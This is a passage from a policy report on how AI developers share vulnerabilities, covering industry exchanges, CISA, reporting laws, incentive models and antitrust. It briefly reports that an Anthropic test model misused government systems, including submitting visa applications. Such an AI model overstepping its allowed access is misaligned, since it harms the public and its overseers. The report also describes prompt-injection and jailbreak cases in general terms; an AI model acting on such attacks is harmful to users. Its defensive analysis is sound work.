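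Admitting more companies would make leaks more likely. The FMF could reduce this risk by sending each company only the detail it needs. A start-up that builds a coding assistant may need to know only that a certain settings file is dangerous and how to block it, while a model developer needs the attack itself to train against it.

On 4 August 2026, members of the NVIDIA-led Open Secure AI Alliance announced a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would be open to a wider range of organisations. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 120 organisations backed the plan. Companies would report security incidents and near misses confidentially, SAFE would notify any organisation affected, and analysts would look for the controls that keep failing. SAFE might then publish tests, detection rules and safe settings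 for other companies to use. No single vendor would control the findings, and the same rules would apply to open and proprietary systems.

SAFE would suit flaws that recur because developers make the same design mistakes. A published test for the image leak, for example, would let every chatbot developer check its own product without knowing whose chatbot had failed. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because nobody publishes attacks that failed or agents' mistakes that did no harm.

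The plan was still a draft in August, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when it launched in July (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). SAFE's members might never learn of a flaw found in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude unless these companies take part or the two exchanges agree to pass warnings to each other.

### CISA's playbook

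The US government published its own procedure for sharing AI flaws two months before the FMF agreement. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how AI developers, suppliers and users can report incidents and vulnerabilities to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. CISA says about 150 specialists helped shape the playbook through two practice exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

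A developer that follows the playbook sends a description of the flaw, the affected model and version, the attacker's prompt, the response it produced and any repair. It also notes whether the attack is new and, if possible, which MITRE ATLAS technique it matches. CISA checks the report, combines it with other information, removes identifying details and decides whom to tell. It may pass the information to companies and foreign partners, within the limits of the report's TLP label. CISA's role is similar to that of an ISAC's analysts, but CISA is a government agency.

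The playbook is voluntary and covers only security. CISA excludes AI safety topics such as risks to human life and health, so the playbook may not cover a jailbreak that produces directions for a weapon, even though the FMF's agreement does. Prompt injection that steals files fits the playbook much better. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gives the playbook's users some legal protection, but only for information that meets the law's definitions, and the law was close to expiring in November 2026.

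There is no public data on how many AI flaws companies have reported this way or how many warnings CISA has sent to rival developers. CISA's ability to run the process has also become less certain. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source said that staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

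### The AI-ISAC and other US plans

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, was to set it up with the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cybersecurity Dive described it as the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats, including model vulnerabilities, and to brief the government, which could then warn other businesses.

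In February 2026 the plan for the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said officials were considering several options and had no timetable. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* also reported that he wanted to avoid a government body that duplicated the industry's own efforts. By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, there was still no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

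In June, the FMF's director told a House subcommittee that strengthening existing trusted channels would be faster than creating new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That is reasonable for the six companies that already have a channel. But for a start-up outside the FMF, an AI-ISAC with open membership could be the first private source of warnings about rivals' flaws.

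Three newer US initiatives have similar aims but do different work. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities that AI systems find in software. The Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though the cyber director did not name them. The vulnerabilities are usually in someone else's program, such as a hospital's records system. The group would help with a pattern like ShadowMQ only if a member's AI found the faulty code in a server that runs models.

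On 1 July 2026, DHS also launched the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience-Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), a formal setting for government and industry to discuss protecting essential services. According to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), they had lacked one for more than a year, since DHS disbanded an earlier council. Andersen had said in February that the replacement would allow groups on particular topics, so it could in principle have one on AI products. Officials and companies would use such a group to discuss policy, and a developer would still need another system to send an urgent warning to a rival's engineers.

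AI companies also lack a sector of their own in this system. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) describes a report urging the government to create one, with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools.

The White House instead chose a new group, the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate the government's work with AI firms, operators of essential services and civil society. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group, as Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. On 12 November the group discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reports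 would describe what attackers do with AI, and only some would involve a flaw in an AI product.

### Government institutes and the Paris Call

Many frontier developers also share information directly with CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute. Meserole describes these arrangements as voluntary and bilateral, meaning each developer deals with the government separately. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute are both well placed to notice when two companies have the same flaw, partly because they received the full set of attacks from the 2026 competition.

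Neither institute is publicly known to run an exchange for sharing one developer's flaws with its rivals. A developer that shares an unreleased model may also insist that the institute keep the results confidential. The institute could still suggest that another company test for a certain kind of attack without naming the original developer, much as an ISAC's analysts do.

On 9 November 2026, several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which goes some way towards an international alert system. The text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to information sharing, reporting and early warning. It calls rapid alerts essential and expressly includes sharing between AI companies.

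The details are much weaker. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and signs that serious harm may follow, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. They set no deadline for sending an alert and name nobody to receive it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA told the press the Call lacks teeth. A flaw that a researcher has demonstrated but nobody has exploited might not count as an incident or a warning sign.

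The list of signatories is more promising. The Dutch version names nine countries, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the FMF, while Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia do not. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that an earlier list from Canada had six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, and that the Call remained open to new signatories. Neither list includes Amazon, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. If the signatories built the mechanism they agreed to explore, half of the FMF's members could use it to warn several companies outside the forum.

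The table compares these channels with CERT/CC, which anyone who finds a flaw can use. CERT/CC published the dates of its warnings in the 2025 jailbreak case.

| Channel | Members | Content | Speed | Legal protection | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector ISACs | Companies in one sector | Attacks and threats | Varies | The 2015 Act, for information that qualifies | No clear picture of who contributes |
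| FMF | Six AI developers | Frontier-model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Not published | A private agreement that limits use | General statements, no figures |
| CISA playbook | CISA's partners; others may report | Security flaws and incidents in AI | No deadlines | The 2015 Act, for information that qualifies | No figures |
| AI-ISAC | Not known to have opened | Threats to AI and to essential services | – | Undecided | – |
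| July 2026 group | AI developers and essential services | Flaws that AI finds in software | Not published | Not published | None known |
| ANCHOR-CI | Government and essential services | Policy and general coordination | Not an alert system | Under discussion in February 2026 | None known |
| SAFE | Draft, with over 120 backers | AI incidents and near misses | "Timely", no deadline | Relies on existing law | None yet |
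| CAISI's channels | Each developer separately | Frontier-model capabilities and risks | Not published | Depends on the arrangement | No figures on warnings to rivals |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Serious incidents and warning signs | "Rapid", no deadline | None created | None yet |
| CERT/CC | Any affected company it identifies | Specific flaws | 17 to 50 days before publication in the 2025 case | Embargo by agreement | Public notices |

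## Secrecy, weak incentives and compulsory reporting

A private channel carries only the warnings its members choose to send. A company that finds a flaw pays for the search, but its rivals get much of the benefit if it warns them. Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to join the first ISACs.

### Why sharing can unravel

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data. Firm 1 spends *x*₁ on security and firm 2 spends *x*₂. Each shares some portion of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If firm 2 shares the portion *θ*₂, firm 1 receives *θ*₂*x*₂ worth of help and chooses its own spending to minimise

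*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁

where *P* is the probability of a breach and *L*₁ is what a breach would cost. More spending or more help lowers *P*, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of help from the other firm replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $10 million alone (an invented figure) and a rule requires both to share half of what they learn. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives help worth about $3.3 million, so both get the same protection for a third less money. In the general version, protection can rise or fall, but each firm's total expected cost always goes down.

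Gordon and colleagues then let the firms choose how much to share, and concluded that they would share nothing. The more firm 1 shares, the less firm 2 spends on its own security, and the less firm 2 then has to offer in return. The model leaves out the cost of sending information and any gain from a rival's breach, and sharing hurts firm 1 only by reducing the help it gets back. A firm that receives nothing would therefore neither gain nor lose by sharing, so the model explains why an exchange breaks down better than it explains why nobody sends a first warning.

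No published evidence settles how well this model fits AI developers. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks might do less testing of its own, as the model predicts, or it might use the collection to test more.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of an exchange for the losses the others suffer, and giving it a fixed rebate so that no member pays a net charge if everyone cooperates. Withholding information would then cost a company money. But the exchange would have to know each member's losses and its chance of a breach, and nobody can reliably estimate the loss from a stolen chatbot conversation. The early ISACs had no such scheme. In a 2002 survey that the economists cite, fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% said they notified nobody.

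### When close competitors share more

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put the rivalry back in. Their two firms sell similar products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then sets its price. Security affects how many customers want firm 1's product:

change in demand for firm 1 = *t*₁ − *kt*₂ + *dt*₂*s*₂ − leakage costs

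Here *t* is a firm's investment and *s* is the portion it shares. Firm 1 gains customers by investing and loses some when firm 2 invests (*k* is between 0 and 1). The third term is the benefit to firm 1 of what firm 2 shares, since customers trust firm 1 more if they know it is learning from its rival. Leakage costs are the customers firm 1 loses if news of its weaknesses gets out, and they grow as firm 1 shares more.

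If *d* is positive and large enough, the firms share, and close competitors share more than distant ones. Sharing raises demand for both products and lets both firms charge more, which matters most to firms with similar products because they are under the most pressure to cut prices. Customers pay more but get better security, and in the model society is still better off than with no sharing. If *d* is negative, neither firm shares anything.

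The two papers disagree mainly because Gordon and colleagues consider only costs, while Gal-Or and Ghose also count the customers a firm can win. The papers disagree less when security costs grow with sales. Sharing then lowers the rival's running costs and lets it cut prices, so each firm has less reason to share. Many AI safeguards have costs of this kind. For example, a filter that checks every answer costs more as people ask more questions.

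The value of *d* for AI developers is unknown. A business deciding whether to use chatbots at all might be reassured to hear that their makers warn each other. But members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) keep their warnings confidential, so customers can't reward firms for sharing them. Even if *d* is positive, firms acting alone share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even that amount is less than would be best for society.

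### Two companies deciding whether to warn each other

In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B each find one flaw a quarter that also affects the other. A warning saves the company that receives it $5 million. Sending one costs the sender $2 million, counting staff time, the risk of a leak, and the customers it might have won if its rival had suffered an attack.

| Profit in $ million (A, B) | B warns A | B stays silent |
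|---|---|---|
| A warns B | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A stays silent | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

A earns $2 million more by staying silent, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay silent and earn nothing, although each would earn $3 million if both sent warnings.

Repeated dealing can change this. Suppose B permanently stops sending warnings if it catches A keeping quiet, and each quarter there is a 90% chance that the two companies will still be dealing with each other in the next. Cooperation from the next quarter onwards is then worth $27 million to A. Silence gains A $2 million now, so it pays only if B's chance of noticing is below about 7%. If the chance of dealing again is only 50%, future cooperation is worth $3 million, and silence pays if B's chance of noticing is below about 67%.

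It is difficult for a developer to notice that a competitor has kept quiet about a flaw, because it would have to learn that the competitor knew of the flaw and when. Google and Microsoft could see from Guan's public account that Anthropic had received a report on Comment and Control in October 2025, but most reports never become public. An exchange that recorded when each member learned of a flaw and when it warned the others would make silence easier to detect.

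When an attack on one company reduces public trust in all of them, warning a competitor can be worthwhile even if the two companies will never deal with each other again. Suppose an attack on B would make people wary of all chatbots and cost A $3 million. Sending a warning that prevents the attack costs A $2 million, so A sends it whatever B does. If the attack would cost A less than $2 million, A still does better by staying silent.

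Sharing is harder to sustain between unequal companies. The 2026 prompt-injection competition suggested that the company with the most resistant model may send more useful warnings than it receives. If A sends four useful warnings for each one it receives, it spends $8 million to save $5 million. Without counting the loss of trust, A would do better to leave the exchange, even though it has the most to teach. But four attacks on B would cost A $12 million in lost trust, which could be enough to keep it in.

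### Reasons for secrecy

Developers give several reasons for keeping flaws secret, and some of them justify much less secrecy than companies practise.

The most persuasive reason for secrecy is that publication tells attackers about a flaw before a fix exists. This is a good reason to delay an advisory, but not to withhold a private warning from a rival, unless the warning is likely to leak. For an ordinary bug, it no longer applies once every affected company has a fix. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a company could use the same argument to keep quiet forever.

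A detailed report may also reveal how a safeguard works. Security engineers usually try to build systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about them except a secret key. A filter trained to recognise jailbreaks has no key, and someone who knows what it detects can word an attack to avoid it. Secrecy therefore protects such a filter, though attackers can learn a lot by trying different wordings. A developer can still tell rivals how an attack works without describing the filter that stops it. Some defences also remain effective after publication, as OpenAI evidently expected when it explained how ChatGPT checks links against an index of public pages.

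Companies also worry about their reputations. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that some security breaches significantly reduced companies' market value. An advisory about a repaired flaw is better news than a breach, and Gal-Or and Ghose point out that even reporting a breach can show customers that a company takes security seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine developers, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, the highest mark in that category. But a customer who compares two vendors by counting their advisories will still favour the one that publishes fewer. Companies therefore have a reputational motive to keep quiet, which doesn't give anyone else a reason to support their silence.

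### Legal exposure

The last reason is that an admission can become evidence. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies also received demands to testify, and that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

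A warning to a rival creates a dated record that the sender knew about a flaw. If the sender was advertising its product as secure at the time, FTC lawyers would want to see that record. But silence offers less protection than it seems to, because the FTC can also demand internal bug reports and emails, and a company that knew of a flaw and told nobody may look worse than one that warned others. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the FTC's investigation to the summer, so a voluntary admission in October did not prompt it.

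Anthropic discovered in late September that a model it was testing had misused government and other systems, including by submitting 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. It told officials in October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports the response from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which warned all AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The case concerned the behaviour of Anthropic's models, not a flaw in a product, but it shows how the government treats a company that comes forward. A company might conclude that it should report sooner, or that reporting brings a public reprimand.

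A company that admits to a shared problem may also be the only one punished for it, at least at first. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic argued that rival systems, including OpenAI's, could be shown to have the same capability officials objected to, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Security experts told the newspaper that fixing this type of issue would take weeks and that new ones might still emerge. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reports that House members from both parties asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment. The Future of Life Institute records that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model,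 but until then any rival with the same weakness had good reason not to mention it.

Legal risk deters companies from warning each other about flaws, especially in writing. Some have also feared that antitrust law forbids such exchanges. A law could reduce the legal risk of sending warnings by barring regulators from using a warning against the company that sent it, while still letting them act on the flaw itself.

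### Whether publication speeds up fixes

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compares how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to those that someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed.

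A companion study, *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang, 2010), examined flaws that affected several vendors at once. Vendors tended to patch faster when more of their competitors, or more vendors in other markets, had the same flaw. One likely reason is that each vendor expected another to publish a fix first, which would expose the rest.

Both studies used older data, mostly on programs that customers installed themselves, and the researchers could not randomly choose which flaws were published. But a few AI cases are consistent with their findings. Google fixed the image leak in NotebookLM, and OpenAI began to act on the one in ChatGPT, only after Rehberger publicised them. These cases come from one persistent researcher. Public criticism may also lead a company to rush out a partial fix, as OpenAI did.

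Secrecy makes most sense when only a few developers can do anything about a flaw. If someone finds a jailbreak that makes six companies' chatbots give directions for a biological weapon, users can't protect themselves by installing or changing anything, so publishing the wording would mainly help attackers. If all six developers get the wording privately and start working on a fix, secrecy does little harm. But the warning has to reach every affected developer, and it isn't clear that CERT/CC managed this with the two jailbreaks it handled in 2025.

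Publication makes the most sense when users have to act, or when nobody knows which products have the flaw. Comment and Control met both conditions, but the vendors issued no advisories. Projects could have protected themselves by restricting their agents' permissions, and nobody had a list of every agent that read strangers' text while holding secret keys.

Many AI flaws fall between these cases. A company can announce the cause of such a flaw, the affected products and the settings that reduce the risk, while sending the working attack only to developers who need it for testing. For most of the coding agent and chatbot flaws described so far, such an announcement would have told an experienced attacker little that they could not work out themselves.

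### Why developers leave public flaws unfixed

Secrecy can't explain failures to act, such as the image leak that kept appearing in new products long after it was public.

One reason is the pressure to release products quickly, which may explain why Google launched Bard Extensions with a leak it already knew about from another product. A company that delays a release loses customers immediately, while an attack may never come. Competition also weakens promises to slow down. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some of them have made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Those pledges concern much larger risks than a leaking chatbot, but in both cases a company that stops to fix something while its rivals keep selling is the only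 one that loses business.

The harm also falls mostly on people other than the developer. When an image leaks a conversation, the user loses the private information. When a coding agent reveals a project's keys, the project's owners have to replace them and may have to pay for the attacker's use of them. Suppose a fix would cost the developer $2 million, while the flaw would cost the developer $1 million and its users $10 million. A developer that counted only its own losses would leave the flaw in place, however many warnings it received.

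The behaviour that makes some features useful also makes them dangerous. People want a coding agent to read issues, run commands and make changes without asking permission each time. Requiring confirmation would block many of the attacks in IDEsaster, but it would also remove part of what customers pay for, and users who see dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. GitHub closed one version of the image leak by turning off images in Copilot Chat. Few companies will turn off a feature that sells their product. They are more likely to call the behaviour a known limitation or exclude it from their reward programmes, as several have done with jailbreaks and prompt injection.

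Developers also rarely have to pay for the damage. Software licences usually disclaim most liability, and a victim of a data leak may struggle to prove which flaw caused it or what it cost. This is beginning to change. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety, according to Curi. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product from 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data caused by a defective product, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply security updates. The directive does not cover some losses, such as stolen business secrets.

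Liability would give developers a reason to act on warnings, but it could also make them less willing to send any, since each warning is evidence of what the sender knew. A rule that counted timely warnings in a company's favour would reduce this conflict.

### What reporting laws require

Governments can also order companies to report. The four main laws differ in what triggers the duty to report and how long a company has to do it.

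| Law | What a company must report | To whom | How fast | Whether rivals learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only through anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents at large developers | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No direct route; the office will publish annual reports |
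| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No direct route |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since September 2026 | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for details | Indirectly, through warnings to users and between national teams |

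SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. None of the shared flaws described so far is known to have met this standard. The law also keeps individual reports out of public records, which protects companies that report but prevents rivals from learning anything specific.

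The RAISE Act uses similar definitions and a shorter deadline. Fines in both states can reach $1 million for a first violation. The duties fall most heavily on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them along with possible remedies. The code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A leak of many users' conversations might qualify because data protection is a fundamental right, but a flaw that a researcher demonstrated and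 nobody exploited probably would not. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the four that deals with ordinary product vulnerabilities. It covers software and devices sold in the EU, including coding assistants that people install, but it may not cover chatbots available only through a website. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users. The national team that receives the report passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

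This duty, too, applies only after a real attack. A researcher found the IDEsaster flaws, so their discovery alone would not have triggered it. From December 2027, the Act will impose further duties that are more useful for shared flaws. A maker that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product will have to tell whoever maintains the component. Makers will also have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, though they can delay this for good reason while users install the update. Silent fixes would then be illegal for the products the Act covers, and any competitor could read what went wrong.

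The component rule would have helped with part of the ShadowMQ problem. A company that built SGLang into its product and found the flaw would have had to tell SGLang's maintainers. It might not have had to tell the makers of other servers that contained copies of the code, because those servers were not part of its product.

### Reports that stop at the regulator

The US government has started to demand reports as well. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI in September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which both belong to the FMF, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Ten days later, after Anthropic's admission, the Super Intelligence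 Force declared that immediate notification was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

The Force is also planning a reporting system that could matter more for shared flaws. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The state laws would require a report only if a jailbreak led to one of their critical incidents. If the new system collected reports of jailbreaks themselves, officials could learn, before anyone was hurt, that the same one worked on several companies' models. The October plans set out no way for competitors to receive these warnings.

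At the NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in lighter rules, but its concern is reasonable. If a private tip from Anthropic could start a legal deadline for OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyers might prefer not to receive such tips.

The savings in Gordon and colleagues' model come from a rule that makes firms share with each other. Under a law that sends reports only to a regulator, firms learn nothing new about their rivals' flaws unless the regulator passes something on. The regulator could do this without naming the company that reported. It could describe the pattern, say which kinds of product to check, and set a deadline for developers to confirm that they had checked. None of the four laws requires the regulator to do this.

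## Whether antitrust law stops developers from sharing flaws

Engineers at one AI developer can warn their counterparts at another about a security flaw directly, without going through a regulator. Some developers hesitate to do so because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The law probably allows almost any honest warning about a security flaw, but it is much stricter about agreements to hold back a product. Most of the dispute over AI and antitrust in autumn 2026 concerned these stricter cases.

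### How US law judges agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that a violation requires an agreement, so a company that acts alone does not break section 1. A developer can publish an advisory for everyone, including rivals, without making any agreement with them. Antitrust law therefore can't explain why some companies fix flaws silently.

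Courts usually apply one of two tests to agreements between competitors. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects or the companies' motives. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output normally fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better or cheaper products.

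Courts give little weight to public safety under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because companies may not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

Exchanging information is not illegal per se. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanging current prices or production plans is risky, particularly when there are few sellers, because it helps rivals avoid undercutting each other. The AI industry has few large sellers, but a rival doesn't learn from a description of a flaw what the sender will charge or when it will release its next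 model.

The Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, and those who win can normally collect three times their losses. A developer's lawyers therefore have to consider the risk of state and private lawsuits even if the federal government approves of an information exchange.

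### Four acts, from a warning to a delay

Suppose again that companies A and B sell products that score CVs, and that hidden text in a CV can determine the score in both. If A tells B about the flaw, B can improve its product and become a stronger competitor, so a court would find little harm to competition. The main risk is that A's engineers also reveal commercial information, such as that the flaw affects a feature due in March, or which customers complained. A can reduce this risk by using a form that has room only for technical details.

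A might also send B the code it uses to strip hidden text from CVs. This helps B compete too, but the legal risk rises slightly if the two companies develop all their defences together, because they would no longer compete on security. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already partly protects joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins may collect only its actual losses.

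The risk is greater if A and B agree on a common safeguard, such as requiring a recruiter's confirmation before either product approves a candidate. Customers who prefer automatic approval can then no longer buy it from either company. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if the safeguard were an open technical standard that any company could adopt or ignore. A secret, binding agreement would be riskier, as would a standard that small competitors couldn't afford to meet. If A and B also agreed to raise their prices to cover the cost, they would be fixing prices, which is illegal whatever the reason.

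The riskiest act is an agreement to delay a release. If A and B agree that neither will launch a version that sends out invitations by itself until both have a fix, they are restricting output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. Felstead examines four versions of a proposal by Alaga and Schuett under which developers would pause work on dangerous models:

- A developer that pauses by its own choice has made no agreement, so it faces little risk.
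- Developers that sign a contract to pause together face considerable risk.
- Developers could each promise an independent auditor to pause whenever any of them fails a test. They would have some argument for the rule of reason, but the promises might still work like a joint restriction.
- Developers that pause because a law orders them to do not violate antitrust law.

Coordinated disclosure rarely requires more than sharing flaws and fixes. An embargo is also an agreement between competitors, but it delays the publication of a flaw, not the sale of a product. A court would probably accept an embargo that lasted only as long as the companies needed to finish their fixes. If the companies also wanted to switch off the vulnerable feature in the meantime, each would be legally safer making that decision alone.

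European law would probably rank the four acts in the same order. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, unless the companies can show benefits that consumers share. Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 has much the same structure. A company can break either law merely by telling a rival its future prices, so developers in the EU and UK have the same reason to keep commercial details out of a warning. The EU also has special rules for joint research. Felstead quotes a 2023 regulation that describes such cooperation as likely to promote technical progress when the companies have complementary skills.

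### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

Companies once had the same fear about sharing information on ordinary cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some were reluctant to share it with competitors because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

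Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* presents this history as a model for AI. It is not a neutral source, since it was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind a pending bill on the subject. It argues that the statement was useful but insufficient, because a federal agency's view of the law can't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, 20 months after the statement. Under the Act's antitrust exemption, private companies, including competitors, do not break antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other respond to them, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the Act made the law much clearer, though it may not have greatly changed what was legal.

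In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress had already let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In February 2026 Congress extended it to the end of September (Cybersecurity Dive), and a temporary funding bill later extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

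Business groups want Congress to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill, Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, so the obstacle has little to do with antitrust.

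If the Act expires, sharing flaws will not become illegal. Courts would go back to judging it under the rule of reason, and most warnings would probably pass. But a lawyer could no longer point to a statute that settles whether sharing is legal, so a company might stop sending warnings until Congress renewed the Act.

### Whether the 2015 Act covers AI flaws

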